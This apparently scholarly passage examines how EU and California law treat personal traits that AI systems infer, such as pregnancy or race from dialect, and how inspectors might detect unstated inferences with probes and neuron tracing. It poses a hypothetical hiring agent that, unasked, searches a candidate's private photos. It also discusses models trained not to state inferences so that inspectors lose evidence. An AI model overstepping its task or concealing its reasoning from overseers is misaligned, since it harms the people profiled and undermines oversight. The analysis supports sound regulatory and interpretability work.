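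The company started more cautiously in Europe. It told users in a notice, quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*, that adverts would not be personalised "to begin" and would depend on the topic of the current conversation and limited information such as general location and device type. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, likewise reports that the selection does not use past chats or memories.

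The European privacy policy already provides for more. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, identifies three modes in it:

| Mode | Information used | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised adverts | Account data, user content, usage and device data, past chats | Consent |
| Generic adverts | Current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Legitimate interest |
| Free without adverts | Not described, but with additional restrictions | Not described |

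Digiday adds that the personalised mode can also draw on memory and on data that advertisers supply.

The personalised mode is profiling on any reading, because the software uses a person's history to predict what will interest her. A user may have mentioned her diet to get suitable recipes from the chatbot. Once she agrees to personalised adverts, the software also uses its stored note of that remark to help decide which products to show her. A trigger based on objective can account for this change because it applies again each time a company uses old data for a new purpose. For chats that reveal sensitive traits, Article 9 requires explicit consent rather than ordinary consent.

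The generic mode is harder to classify. Advertisers call this method contextual, because it matches an advert to its surroundings. A tyre company that advertises in a car magazine needs no information about the reader. In a chatbot, however, the surroundings are what one person has just written, often about her own life. If a user asked how to cope with morning sickness and the software chose an advert based on the topic alone, the provider could argue that it had not evaluated her. But her message, linked to her account, probably reveals that she is pregnant, and a legitimate interest does not satisfy Article 9. The provider could keep adverts out of conversations about health, though its software would first have to identify them.

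Job adverts raise the same problem under the AI Act. The European Commission considers software high-risk whenever it uses profiling to target job adverts, but it excludes adverts placed only according to the content around them. If a user told a chatbot that she had lost her job as an accountant and it then showed her a vacancy, the content around the advert would be information about her.

How a law classifies a service can matter as much as what the service infers. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under this law, but as a very large search engine, not a platform. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers the parts of the service that retrieve information and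 leaves its conversations largely uncovered. For example, it should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but may not cover a discussion of whom to vote for.

The Commission had a reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. Platforms are usually not liable for content that their users upload, and Stan argues that the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content. But the EU's ban on using sensitive data for adverts applies only to platforms. This clear, inference-based rule therefore does not appear to cover the conversations in which people reveal the most, although the GDPR still does.

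### Who is responsible for what an agent decides to find out?

Suppose the building firm's agent looks through a candidate's public photographs, finds one from a baby shower and notes that she is probably pregnant. The provider built the agent and the manager set its goal, but nobody asked it to look into her private life. The agent chose to open the photographs. Because it is not a legal person, the law has to attribute that choice to the firm, the provider or both.

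Under the GDPR, the firm is the most obvious controller, because the agent was working towards the firm's goal. The firm could object that a controller decides both why and how to process data, and that the firm never decided to examine anyone's photographs. A 2018 judgment of the Court of Justice makes this a weak defence. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken notes about people they visited at home. The members chose what to write down, and the community said it neither required the notes nor had access to them. The Court held that the community could be a controller jointly with its members, because it had organised and encouraged the preaching that the notes served. A firm that sends an agent to find candidates has at least as much influence over the result.

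The provider may share the responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that an online clothes shop was jointly responsible for collecting its visitors' data through Facebook's "Like" button, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, a provider that designed its agent to search for personal information by default might be responsible for the search, and the firm for using the results to choose whom to interview. If the provider also kept the results to train its models or select adverts, it would itself be a controller for that use. The Court has not yet ruled on an agent, so this division of responsibility is only a plausible extension of its cases.

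An agent's choices would be easier to attribute if someone had first specified what it may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an agent's authority as four sets of permissions, covering the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Companies commonly control access to data but seldom write down which conclusions software may draw from it. The building firm could permit its agent to assess candidates' experience and forbid it to assess their health. If the agent then noted a pregnancy, the firm could show that it had set a limit, and the question would be why the provider's product had not followed it. If the firm had set no limits, it would find it harder to blame the provider.

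Limits on what an agent may infer are harder to enforce than limits on which tools it may use. Software can block an agent from a website, but an agent that opens a page for a permitted reason may still make a forbidden inference from it. Darapaneni and colleagues also propose an auditable record that runs from the source data through each inference to the final action. This record would help show whether the pregnancy affected the choice of candidates, but it would also be a new file of sensitive information about people who had never contacted the firm.

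These rules become much weaker when a private individual gives the instruction. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", an exemption meant for things like private letters and address books. The AI Act's definition of a deployer similarly leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who asks an agent to find out everything about his neighbour may therefore have no duties under either law. An agent like the one that Paleka and colleagues tested would make such an investigation cheap.

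The Court has held that the household exemption does not cover publishing information about other people on a website that anyone can read (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or using a home security camera that also films the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). The man would lose the exemption if he posted the dossier online. If he only read it, the question would be whether gathering facts on someone outside his household is purely personal. *Ryneš* partly supports the neighbour, but the homeowner there was continuously recording a public space, not reading pages that were already public.

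Private hiring is another uncertain case. Parents who tell an agent to find a trustworthy nanny are using AI to recruit, which is high-risk when a company does it, and the agent may look into a candidate's health, relationships and debts. The parents could argue that childcare is a household matter, and the candidate could reply that she is applying for a job. If the parents are right, she has fewer rights against them than the bookkeeper has against the building firm, although the agent may have learned more about her.

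The GDPR still covers the provider in both cases, because Recital 18 says that the regulation applies to controllers and processors who supply the means for household activities. It is harder to decide whether the provider is a controller or a processor, which handles data on someone else's instructions. If it is only a processor for the man investigating his neighbour, its duties are mainly to keep the data secure and follow his instructions, which does little to protect the neighbour. If it is a controller, it needs its own legal basis for compiling a dossier on a person who has never used its product, and it might have to tell her that the dossier exists. The AI Act adds little, because Annex III does not list investigating a neighbour.

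## Does an inference count in law if the model never states it?

When the building firm's agent noted that a candidate was probably pregnant, it created a record that she could ask to see and an inspector could find. It could instead have left her off the shortlist without writing anything about pregnancy. Or it could have recommended her, even though someone with the right tools could have read the pregnancy from the model's activations. The statutes do not make clear whether the agent would have inferred anything in the last two cases, because "the system infers a trait" can mean three things:

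- Readability: someone could read the trait from the model's activations.
- Effect: the trait changes what the system does.
- Record: the system states the trait or stores it.

The three readings give different answers even in simple cases:

| Case | Readability | Effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pastes in a shopping list that suggests pregnancy and gets an ordinary recipe | Probably | No | No |
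| She gets a recipe without unpasteurised cheese, and no explanation | Probably | Yes | No |
| An agent rejects a candidate because she is pregnant but gives other reasons | Probably | Yes | No |
| A chatbot saves the note "probably pregnant" and never uses it | Probably | No | Yes |

### What the statutes support

The GDPR's definition of personal data is arguably broad enough to cover an inference that a model never states. Article 4 lists storage and use as separate examples of processing, so a company can process information without keeping it. Profiling also requires the company to use the data "to evaluate" someone. A trait that can be read from a chatbot's internal state while it writes a recipe could therefore be personal data even though nobody has profiled the customer.

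For sensitive traits, it may matter less whether the model states the inference, because the Court of Justice looks at what data can reveal. A shopping list, for example, may be health data before any model processes it. A model's activations matter mainly when the model detects something that no human reader would deduce from the list. The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether such a detection counts if nobody reads it.

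Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice partly support the view that an unstated inference counts if it affects the person. In *Nowak*, the Court held that information can relate to a person through its effect on them, and in *SCHUFA* it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. But the examiner's comments in *Nowak* and the score in *SCHUFA* both existed as records. The Court does not appear to have decided a case in which the only sign of an inference was a different outcome.

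The AI Act offers little support for the readability reading. Its rule on profiling uses the GDPR's definition, and its rules on emotion recognition depend on a system's purpose. A regulator who favoured the effect reading could argue that, because the Act's definition of AI includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", a recruitment tool might evaluate applicants' health even though nobody told it to. The Commission's draft guidelines support the opposite view, because they refer to the provider's intent.

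California's privacy act is closest to the record reading. It defines an inference broadly, as the derivation of information, assumptions or conclusions from evidence, and does not require anyone to state it. However, an inference is personal information only if the company draws it to create a profile, and activations that nobody examines are hard to call a profile. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The amendment covers a model that would reveal a customer's pregnancy if asked. It is less clear whether it covers a model that takes the pregnancy into account but never mentions it, and no California court or regulator appears to have ruled on the point.

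### Weights, activations and saved files

Information about a person can be in a model's weights (its parameters), its activations, or a file that the system saves. The weights contain general associations, such as the one between prenatal vitamins and pregnancy, which describe nobody in particular. They may also contain facts about people in the training data, such as a politician's birthplace.

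Most systems discard activations after the reply, although some providers keep part of them for minutes or hours to avoid processing the same long document again. Discarding activations quickly probably does not put them outside data-protection law. In a 2019 case about police cameras in South Wales, the High Court of England and Wales held that the police processed the biometric data of everyone whose face they scanned, even though the software deleted the data almost immediately if it found no match. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because the police software measured each face to identify people, whereas a chatbot does not calculate its activations to find out who is pregnant.

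Saved files include profiles, notes in a chatbot's memory and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text or a person's activity so that software can compare it with others. A shop might store one for each customer and use it to choose adverts. No field would be labelled "pregnant", but the embeddings of pregnant customers might be similar enough for a simple classifier to identify them. Whether the shop has stored a customer's pregnancy depends on how easily someone could read it from the numbers, so the record reading does not entirely avoid the problem of readability.

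### When a model itself contains personal data

European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's parameters contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data. But that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that authorities must assess each model individually.

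Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download.

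The developer has to supply the evidence, such as the results of testing the model against known attacks. If the documents do not show that its measures worked, the authority can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. Some models cannot be anonymous because of what they are for. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice.

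This extractability test does not settle the status of activations, because it protects people whose data the developer used for training. The EDPB notes that models often make inferences about other people, but it does not assess those inferences. The customer with the shopping list may never have appeared in the training data, so a model could pass the test even if someone could read her pregnancy from its activations. The Opinion also expressly leaves out the rules on sensitive data, profiling and automated decisions.

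According to the EDPB, the GDPR still applies to personal data that a company processes while using an anonymous model. The GDPR therefore covers the shopping list. It is unsettled whether the activations contain a further piece of personal data, her pregnancy, which she could ask to see or correct.

A regulator could extend the test to activations by analogy. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and that statistically inferred data can be personal data even if it is inaccurate. But the result would depend on who holds the model. A provider that runs the model can record its activations and train a probe on them, whereas a shop that pays for access over the internet normally receives only text. An inference that a customer is pregnant might then be personal data for the provider but not for the shop. No court or regulator appears to have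 adopted or rejected this extension.

### Judging people by their dialect

A trait can matter a great deal to a person even if it is never stated. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people differently when they write in African American English. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard American English versions that had the same meaning, and also used a second set of tweets without matched meanings. They inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. Only the dialect changed within a matched pair, so any difference in the probabilities must have come from the dialect.

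The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its strongest associations with speakers of the dialect included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and were least likely to match them with jobs such as professor or economist.

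The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives figures for two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said:

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

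No court would decide a case this way, and most of the models were already old in 2024, so the figures do not predict how often a real system would treat someone unfairly. They do show that a model can treat people differently because of their dialect without producing any statement about race that an inspector could find.

The study does not establish that the models classified the speakers as Black. They could have learned to associate the dialect itself with bad qualities, perhaps from web pages that mock it. Hofmann and colleagues ruled out a different explanation, a general bias against dialects or mistakes, by testing Appalachian English and text with random errors.

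Training on people's ratings of a model's answers did not solve the problem. When asked directly, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained this way, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with African American English were not significantly better. This compares only two models, which may have differed in other ways, but it shows that a model's statements about a group can improve while its judgments of people who write like members of that group do not.

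### What later studies found

Newer models have not eliminated the effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He gave them short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English:

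| Judgment | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |

These gaps are very large, but the result for hireability rests on only 15 pairs of texts. Törnberg also created the pairs by systematically adding dialect features, so the texts may contain more of these features than ordinary writing does. Developers have released newer models since his tests.

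Names had the opposite effect on hiring. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by about 3 percentage points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An employer that tested its software only by changing the names on CVs could conclude that the software slightly favoured Black applicants, and miss that it marked applicants down for their dialect.

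How an employer uses a model can also affect how biased its judgments are. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was generally larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the effect rose by about half. This is worrying for recruitment, where software often ranks applicants against one another. In contrast to the 2024 study, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, so models are not reliably less biased when a trait is explicit.

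A dialect can also change a model's behaviour with mixed effects for the user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two small open models on subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative about sensitive subjects. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves with help from a language model, so native speakers might get different results.

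Some evidence also connects activations to behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models tended to continue text in standard English even when it began in African American English. Adding the average difference in activations between the two dialects to the models' activations made them more likely to continue in the user's dialect. The experiment did not test how the models judge people.

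### The cost of counting every readable trait

If the law counted a trait as inferred whenever it was readable, nearly every language model would be making inferences about people all the time. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, the evidence of users' traits was in how they wrote and what they asked about, which a model has to process to reply.

Suppose a user used her right of access to ask a provider for everything it had inferred about her. Under the readability reading, the provider might have to train a probe for each trait and run it on her conversations. This would create a file on her health, religion and sexual orientation that had not existed before she asked. An inspector checking the provider's answer would need the same file.

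Treating a trait as inferred whenever someone could read it from a system's data also has no obvious limit. A classifier could probably detect a pregnancy from an email stored on a server, but few people would say that the server had inferred it. A trait can be readable from a set of numbers without the system having drawn any conclusion from them.

The best argument for counting readable traits is that doing so would protect people before anyone misused the information. A company that saved activations or embeddings could decide years later to search them for pregnant customers. But a law could deal with this risk by limiting how long companies keep such data, without treating every reply as profiling. Once a company ran a probe on the data, the output would be an explicit prediction about a person, which the record reading already covers.

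### The cost of counting only records

Records are much easier to regulate because a customer can ask to see a note, correct it or have it deleted, and an inspector can search for it. But if only records counted, a firm could comply by preventing its model from stating what it infers. The building firm could instruct its assistant never to mention pregnancy, religion or race, and the assistant could still produce the same ranking. The dialect studies suggest this is a realistic danger, because the models' judgments changed even though race was never mentioned.

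Such a rule would also have to specify what counts as stating a trait. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. If a note such as "she is probably pregnant" in that reasoning triggered legal duties, providers would have a reason to train models not to write it. Inspectors would then lose useful evidence, while the inference might still affect the answer.

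The effect reading avoids this loophole, but it covers too much if every effect counts. It would even cover a chatbot that helps a customer by leaving unpasteurised cheese out of a recipe. A narrower version could apply only when a trait changes how a system evaluates a person or what it offers them in a matter such as employment or credit. This would fit the GDPR's definition of profiling fairly well, because the firm is already using the data to evaluate someone. It would be harder to enforce than a rule about records, since one rejected applicant cannot tell what the outcome would have been without the trait. An inspector would have to compare how the system treats many similar people.

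A legislature would also have to decide whether using a proxy for a trait counts as inferring the trait. If software gave lower scores to applicants who wrote in African American English, its provider could say the model reacted to their grammar and never inferred their race. Hofmann and colleagues' experiment could not disprove that claim, and the applicants would be worse off even if it were true.

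## Can an inspector read an unstated trait inside a model?

Suppose an inspector suspects that a recruitment assistant has inferred which applicants are pregnant, but finds no record of it. The easiest step is to ask the model. If its answers are inconclusive, the inspector can look for the trait in the model's activations, which requires the provider's help unless the model is one that anyone can download. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on traits such as gender, age and income.

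### Asking the model

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested whether models will guess who is asking a question that contains no clues. They used 212 questions about subjects such as finance, health care and travel, including "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked 18 models for the gender, race, income and education of the person asking, and whether that person lived in a city. The questions contain no evidence of any of these, so the right response is to abstain. The main measure was the response rate for each trait:

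response rate = questions for which the model names a value ÷ all questions

GPT-4.1 Mini attributed 157 of the questions to men and 53 to women, a response rate of 99%, when the ideal rate is zero. Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed nearly every time, but GPT-5 almost always abstained. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for over 95% of the questions. When models guessed, they mostly chose white, urban, well-off and highly educated, and usually male.

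These rates partly reflect the models following instructions, because the researchers told them to choose the best option in each category and gave them only two, such as "Male" and "Female". When the researchers added "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. They made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

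Models can also answer badly when a conversation contains some evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, real conversations from people who had reported their own traits. Kimi named the right gender 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a program that always chose the most common one. It also beat that kind of program on English proficiency, but not on age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. It chose common answers such as "male" and "18–34" too often.

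A model's answers about a user can also change with the wording of a question and the order of its options. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, varied both in multiple-choice questions put to three small open models. On average, only 72–78% of the versions produced the model's most common answer for that user. An inspector who asked once might record an answer that other versions of the question would not produce.

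Even if a model answers consistently, it may infer the trait only when the inspector asks. Attributing the cruise question to a woman doesn't show that the model had assigned the writer a gender while giving travel advice. If the model declines to guess, that shows even less, because developers can train it not to state its guesses. Asking is still a useful first check, since an assistant that readily names an applicant's likely health problems for an inspector might do the same for an employer.

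### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a trait from a model's activations. The usual kind calculates a probability p:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, often the last token of the conversation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w, then adds up the results and a constant, b. The sigmoid function, σ, turns this total into a number between 0 and 1.

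Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b was −0.2. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the probe's estimated probability of pregnancy would be about 65%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, h contains 4,096 activations.

To train a probe, researchers need conversations from people whose traits they know. They run each conversation through the model, save h, and adjust w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the right answers. The model's own parameters stay the same. The researchers then test the probe on new conversations, ideally from different people, because a probe tested on the same people could succeed by recognising their style. If a trait has more than two categories, the probe has a separate set of weights for each category.

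### What the words alone give away

A 2024 study by Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had generated the conversations by playing users with given traits. The "reading" probes used activations from after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, while the "control" probes used activations from the end of the user's own message. Accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, which the study presented as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user.

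In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy the text itself could explain by training a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. Garg did not give the classifier Llama's activations or any information about language beyond the training examples.

| Trait | Always choosing the most common category | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
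|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes did about as well as the words-only classifier, and the control probes did slightly worse. The control probes matter more to an inspector, because in ordinary use nobody has just asked the model to describe the user.

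Garg proposes to judge every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input can already achieve, which here is the words-only score. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe can show that a model has computed something extra only within that range:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

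For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the reading probe scored 0.94. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. The probe's score is therefore (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the way from the floor to the ceiling. This result is mostly noise because the floor and ceiling are so close together. The floor is an estimate with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.94, and the share would be 45% at the bottom of that interval and zero at the top.

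The floor is high largely because the conversations are artificial, and the models playing the users wrote the trait into what they said. When Garg trained the words-only classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy for gender fell from 0.92 to 0.76, so some of the clues it had learned came from GPT-3.5's style rather than from the trait. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama represents its users' traits. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait.

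Other probes have passed this test. Researchers trained probes to recognise true statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. A words-only classifier trained the same way scored 0.49, no better than chance, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with translations. The probes scored 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the words-only classifier and a perfect score. An inspector could copy this design by training a probe for pregnancy on conversations about food and testing it on conversations about work.

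How much the floor matters depends on what the inspector has to prove. If the law counted every readable trait as an inference, a probe would be enough. But with a floor this high, the words-only classifier would also be enough, and the inspector would not need to examine the model's internals. To show that the model itself had inferred the trait, the inspector would need a probe that is clearly more accurate than the words-only classifier.

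### Probes on real conversations

Probes do much worse on conversations with real people. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two sets of English conversations. One set had 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other had 26,521 conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. All participants had reported their own traits, and none appeared in both the training and the test data.

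The researchers scored the probes with macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, so a probe that misses small groups scores badly. For most traits, Gemma's scores on the larger set stayed below 0.3. The best scores across both models and datasets were about 0.4, or about 0.7 when the probe chose between two equally common categories. Most probes still did better than guessing at some later layers, so the activations contained some evidence of the traits.

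A score may be low because one conversation reveals too little about a person for any model to do well, even if the model overlooked nothing. In the larger set, about three-quarters of the conversations began with a question the researchers had supplied, such as a request for popular cafés in Pondicherry. Zaman and Garimella's much better result for gender, 0.76, came from complete ChatGPT histories and a score that gave large categories more weight.

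Holmov and colleagues found another reason to distrust results from artificial data. They added statements such as "I don't have much money" to unrelated requests and trained probes on the model's activations. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations. An inspector who tested a probe only on invented applicants could greatly overestimate how well it works on real ones.

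The last of these scores differs from Neplenbroek and colleagues' scores because Holmov and colleagues trained their probes to predict what the model itself would answer about its user, whether or not the answer was true. This may be closer to what a regulator needs, because false inferences can do harm too. But predicting what a model would answer if asked does not show that it had already reached that answer. The researchers also compared their probes with probes trained on random numbers, not with a words-only classifier, so the wording may again explain part of the score.

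### Tracing individual neurons

Instead of training a classifier on all the activations at once, an inspector can try to find the particular neurons that contribute to an output. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is a single number. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B roughly as follows:

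contribution = v × ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation and m is the total score of the tokens the model is most likely to produce next. The second factor estimates how much m would change if v changed slightly. The researchers replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations to make this factor easier to calculate. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions and read short descriptions of them written by another language model.

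For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this procedure found 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. The model had therefore used the fact that Dallas is in Texas without stating it in its answer. An inspector would hope to detect an unstated pregnancy in the same way.

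Arora and colleagues also applied the method to inferences about users. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers wrote the reply up to the gender field, which the model then had to fill in. They found neurons whose contributions differed with the gender the model chose. One neuron, whose description mentions gender markers, accounted for about 5% of the output score when the answer was male and 1% otherwise, and it separated the two groups of examples perfectly.

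The researchers call this dataset "relatively contrived". They designed it that way because their method works backwards from an output, so they needed the model to state the user's gender. This is a serious problem for inspectors, who have no such word to start from when a model never states a trait. An inspector could instead start from the assistant's decision to reject an applicant, but would then have to recognise the pregnancy among hundreds of neurons with vague descriptions. Arora and colleagues have since developed a system that automates much of the tracing and description.

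They also found that the model does not store its inferences about the user at a fixed token. A model might infer a pregnancy at the words "prenatal vitamins" but retain little of that inference by the end of the conversation, so a probe that examined only the last token could miss it.

### Translating activations into words

A probe can find only the traits it was trained to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes methods that express activations directly in words. A model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens, the simplest of these methods, applies that step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the words that would score highest if the model stopped there. If "pregnant" scored highly in a middle layer but never appeared in the reply, the inspector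 would have a reason to investigate further. The method would miss a trait that the model does not represent as a likely next word.

A more flexible method, LatentQA, trains a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. An inspector could ask the decoder an open question, such as what the activations reveal about the user, and might learn about a trait nobody had thought to test. The main drawback is that each inspected model needs its own decoder. Holmov and colleagues did not compare their method with LatentQA because they would have had to train a decoder for every model and dataset.

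The decoder also makes it harder to tell which model made the inference. If the inspected model's activations represent only "prenatal vitamins" and the decoder outputs "this user is pregnant", the decoder may have made the inference itself. An inspector could check by giving another language model the text of the conversation and asking it the same question. If its answers were just as good, the decoder's answers would be weak evidence that the inspected model had inferred anything.

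The same problem affects the embeddings that shops use to compare customers. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) used a language model to label patterns in embeddings that recorded only which product categories people had bought and roughly how often. It prompted the model to infer each group's life stage, lifestyle or type of household. If an inspector's tool labelled a group "expecting a baby" in this way, it might be adding an inference that the shop had never made.

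Labels can also be wrong. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model's activations for written profiles of users. The profiles formed clearly separate groups that looked like people with similar tastes, but the groups reflected the wording of the profiles. They matched the genres that 1,500 users had actually reviewed, such as romance and crime, no better than chance.

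Developers could make translation less necessary by building models differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that divides its final activations into contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is the sum of these contributions, so an inspector could see how much a known concept added. But if pregnancy were not among the known concepts, it could still affect the output through the other two parts.

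### What positive and negative results prove

Suppose the inspector recruits volunteers, half of them pregnant, and removes every mention of pregnancy from their conversations with the recruitment assistant. On the test conversations, a classifier that sees only the words is right 70% of the time. A probe of the model's activations is right 85% of the time, so it makes half as many errors. The inspector may conclude that evidence of pregnancy is more accessible in the activations than in the words, probably because the model has combined clues that the simple classifier missed. A better classifier might match the probe, so the inspector should try several.

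The result would not prove that the assistant used the pregnancy in its recommendations or that the provider kept a record of it. Proving use would require an intervention. If the classifier and the probe had both scored 85%, the inspector could still read the trait but could not tell whether the model had done more than encode the words it was given.

A negative result shows only that one kind of probe, trained on particular conversations, failed to find the trait at the layers and tokens it examined. Garg's reanalysis of a model trained on the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play, shows how easily a probe can miss information that is in the activations. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, below the 80% baseline obtained from a record of who had placed each disc. When the categories were instead "mine", "theirs"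 and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe was right 99% of the time. The first probe had failed because it used the wrong categories. A probe for pregnancy might similarly miss a broader feature, such as "will soon need time off".

The inspector can make a negative result more convincing by running the same procedure on a trait that the activations are known to contain. If the probe finds that trait but not pregnancy, the failure is less likely to come from a badly designed test.

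### Unequal answers without an inferred trait

Even if a model has not inferred a trait, its answers may differ between groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the end of real conversations, and recorded the answers of three open models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

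The topic of the earlier conversation explained much more than the user's traits did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic added at least $173 to the gap, while a difference in group added at most $14. In a similar analysis, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for work.

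However, topics varied between groups. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. The topic acted as a proxy for age, even though the models need not have inferred anyone's age. Topics explain only part of the differences between groups, since the influence of users' traits fell by about 14% when the researchers controlled for topic. The participants came from data-labelling platforms and had not asked the added questions themselves, so the pattern may differ in ordinary use.

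The researchers also told the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, but this worked only for political questions. An inspector who searched the activations for age could find nothing and so miss the lower salaries.

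## How can an inspector show that a model acts on a trait?

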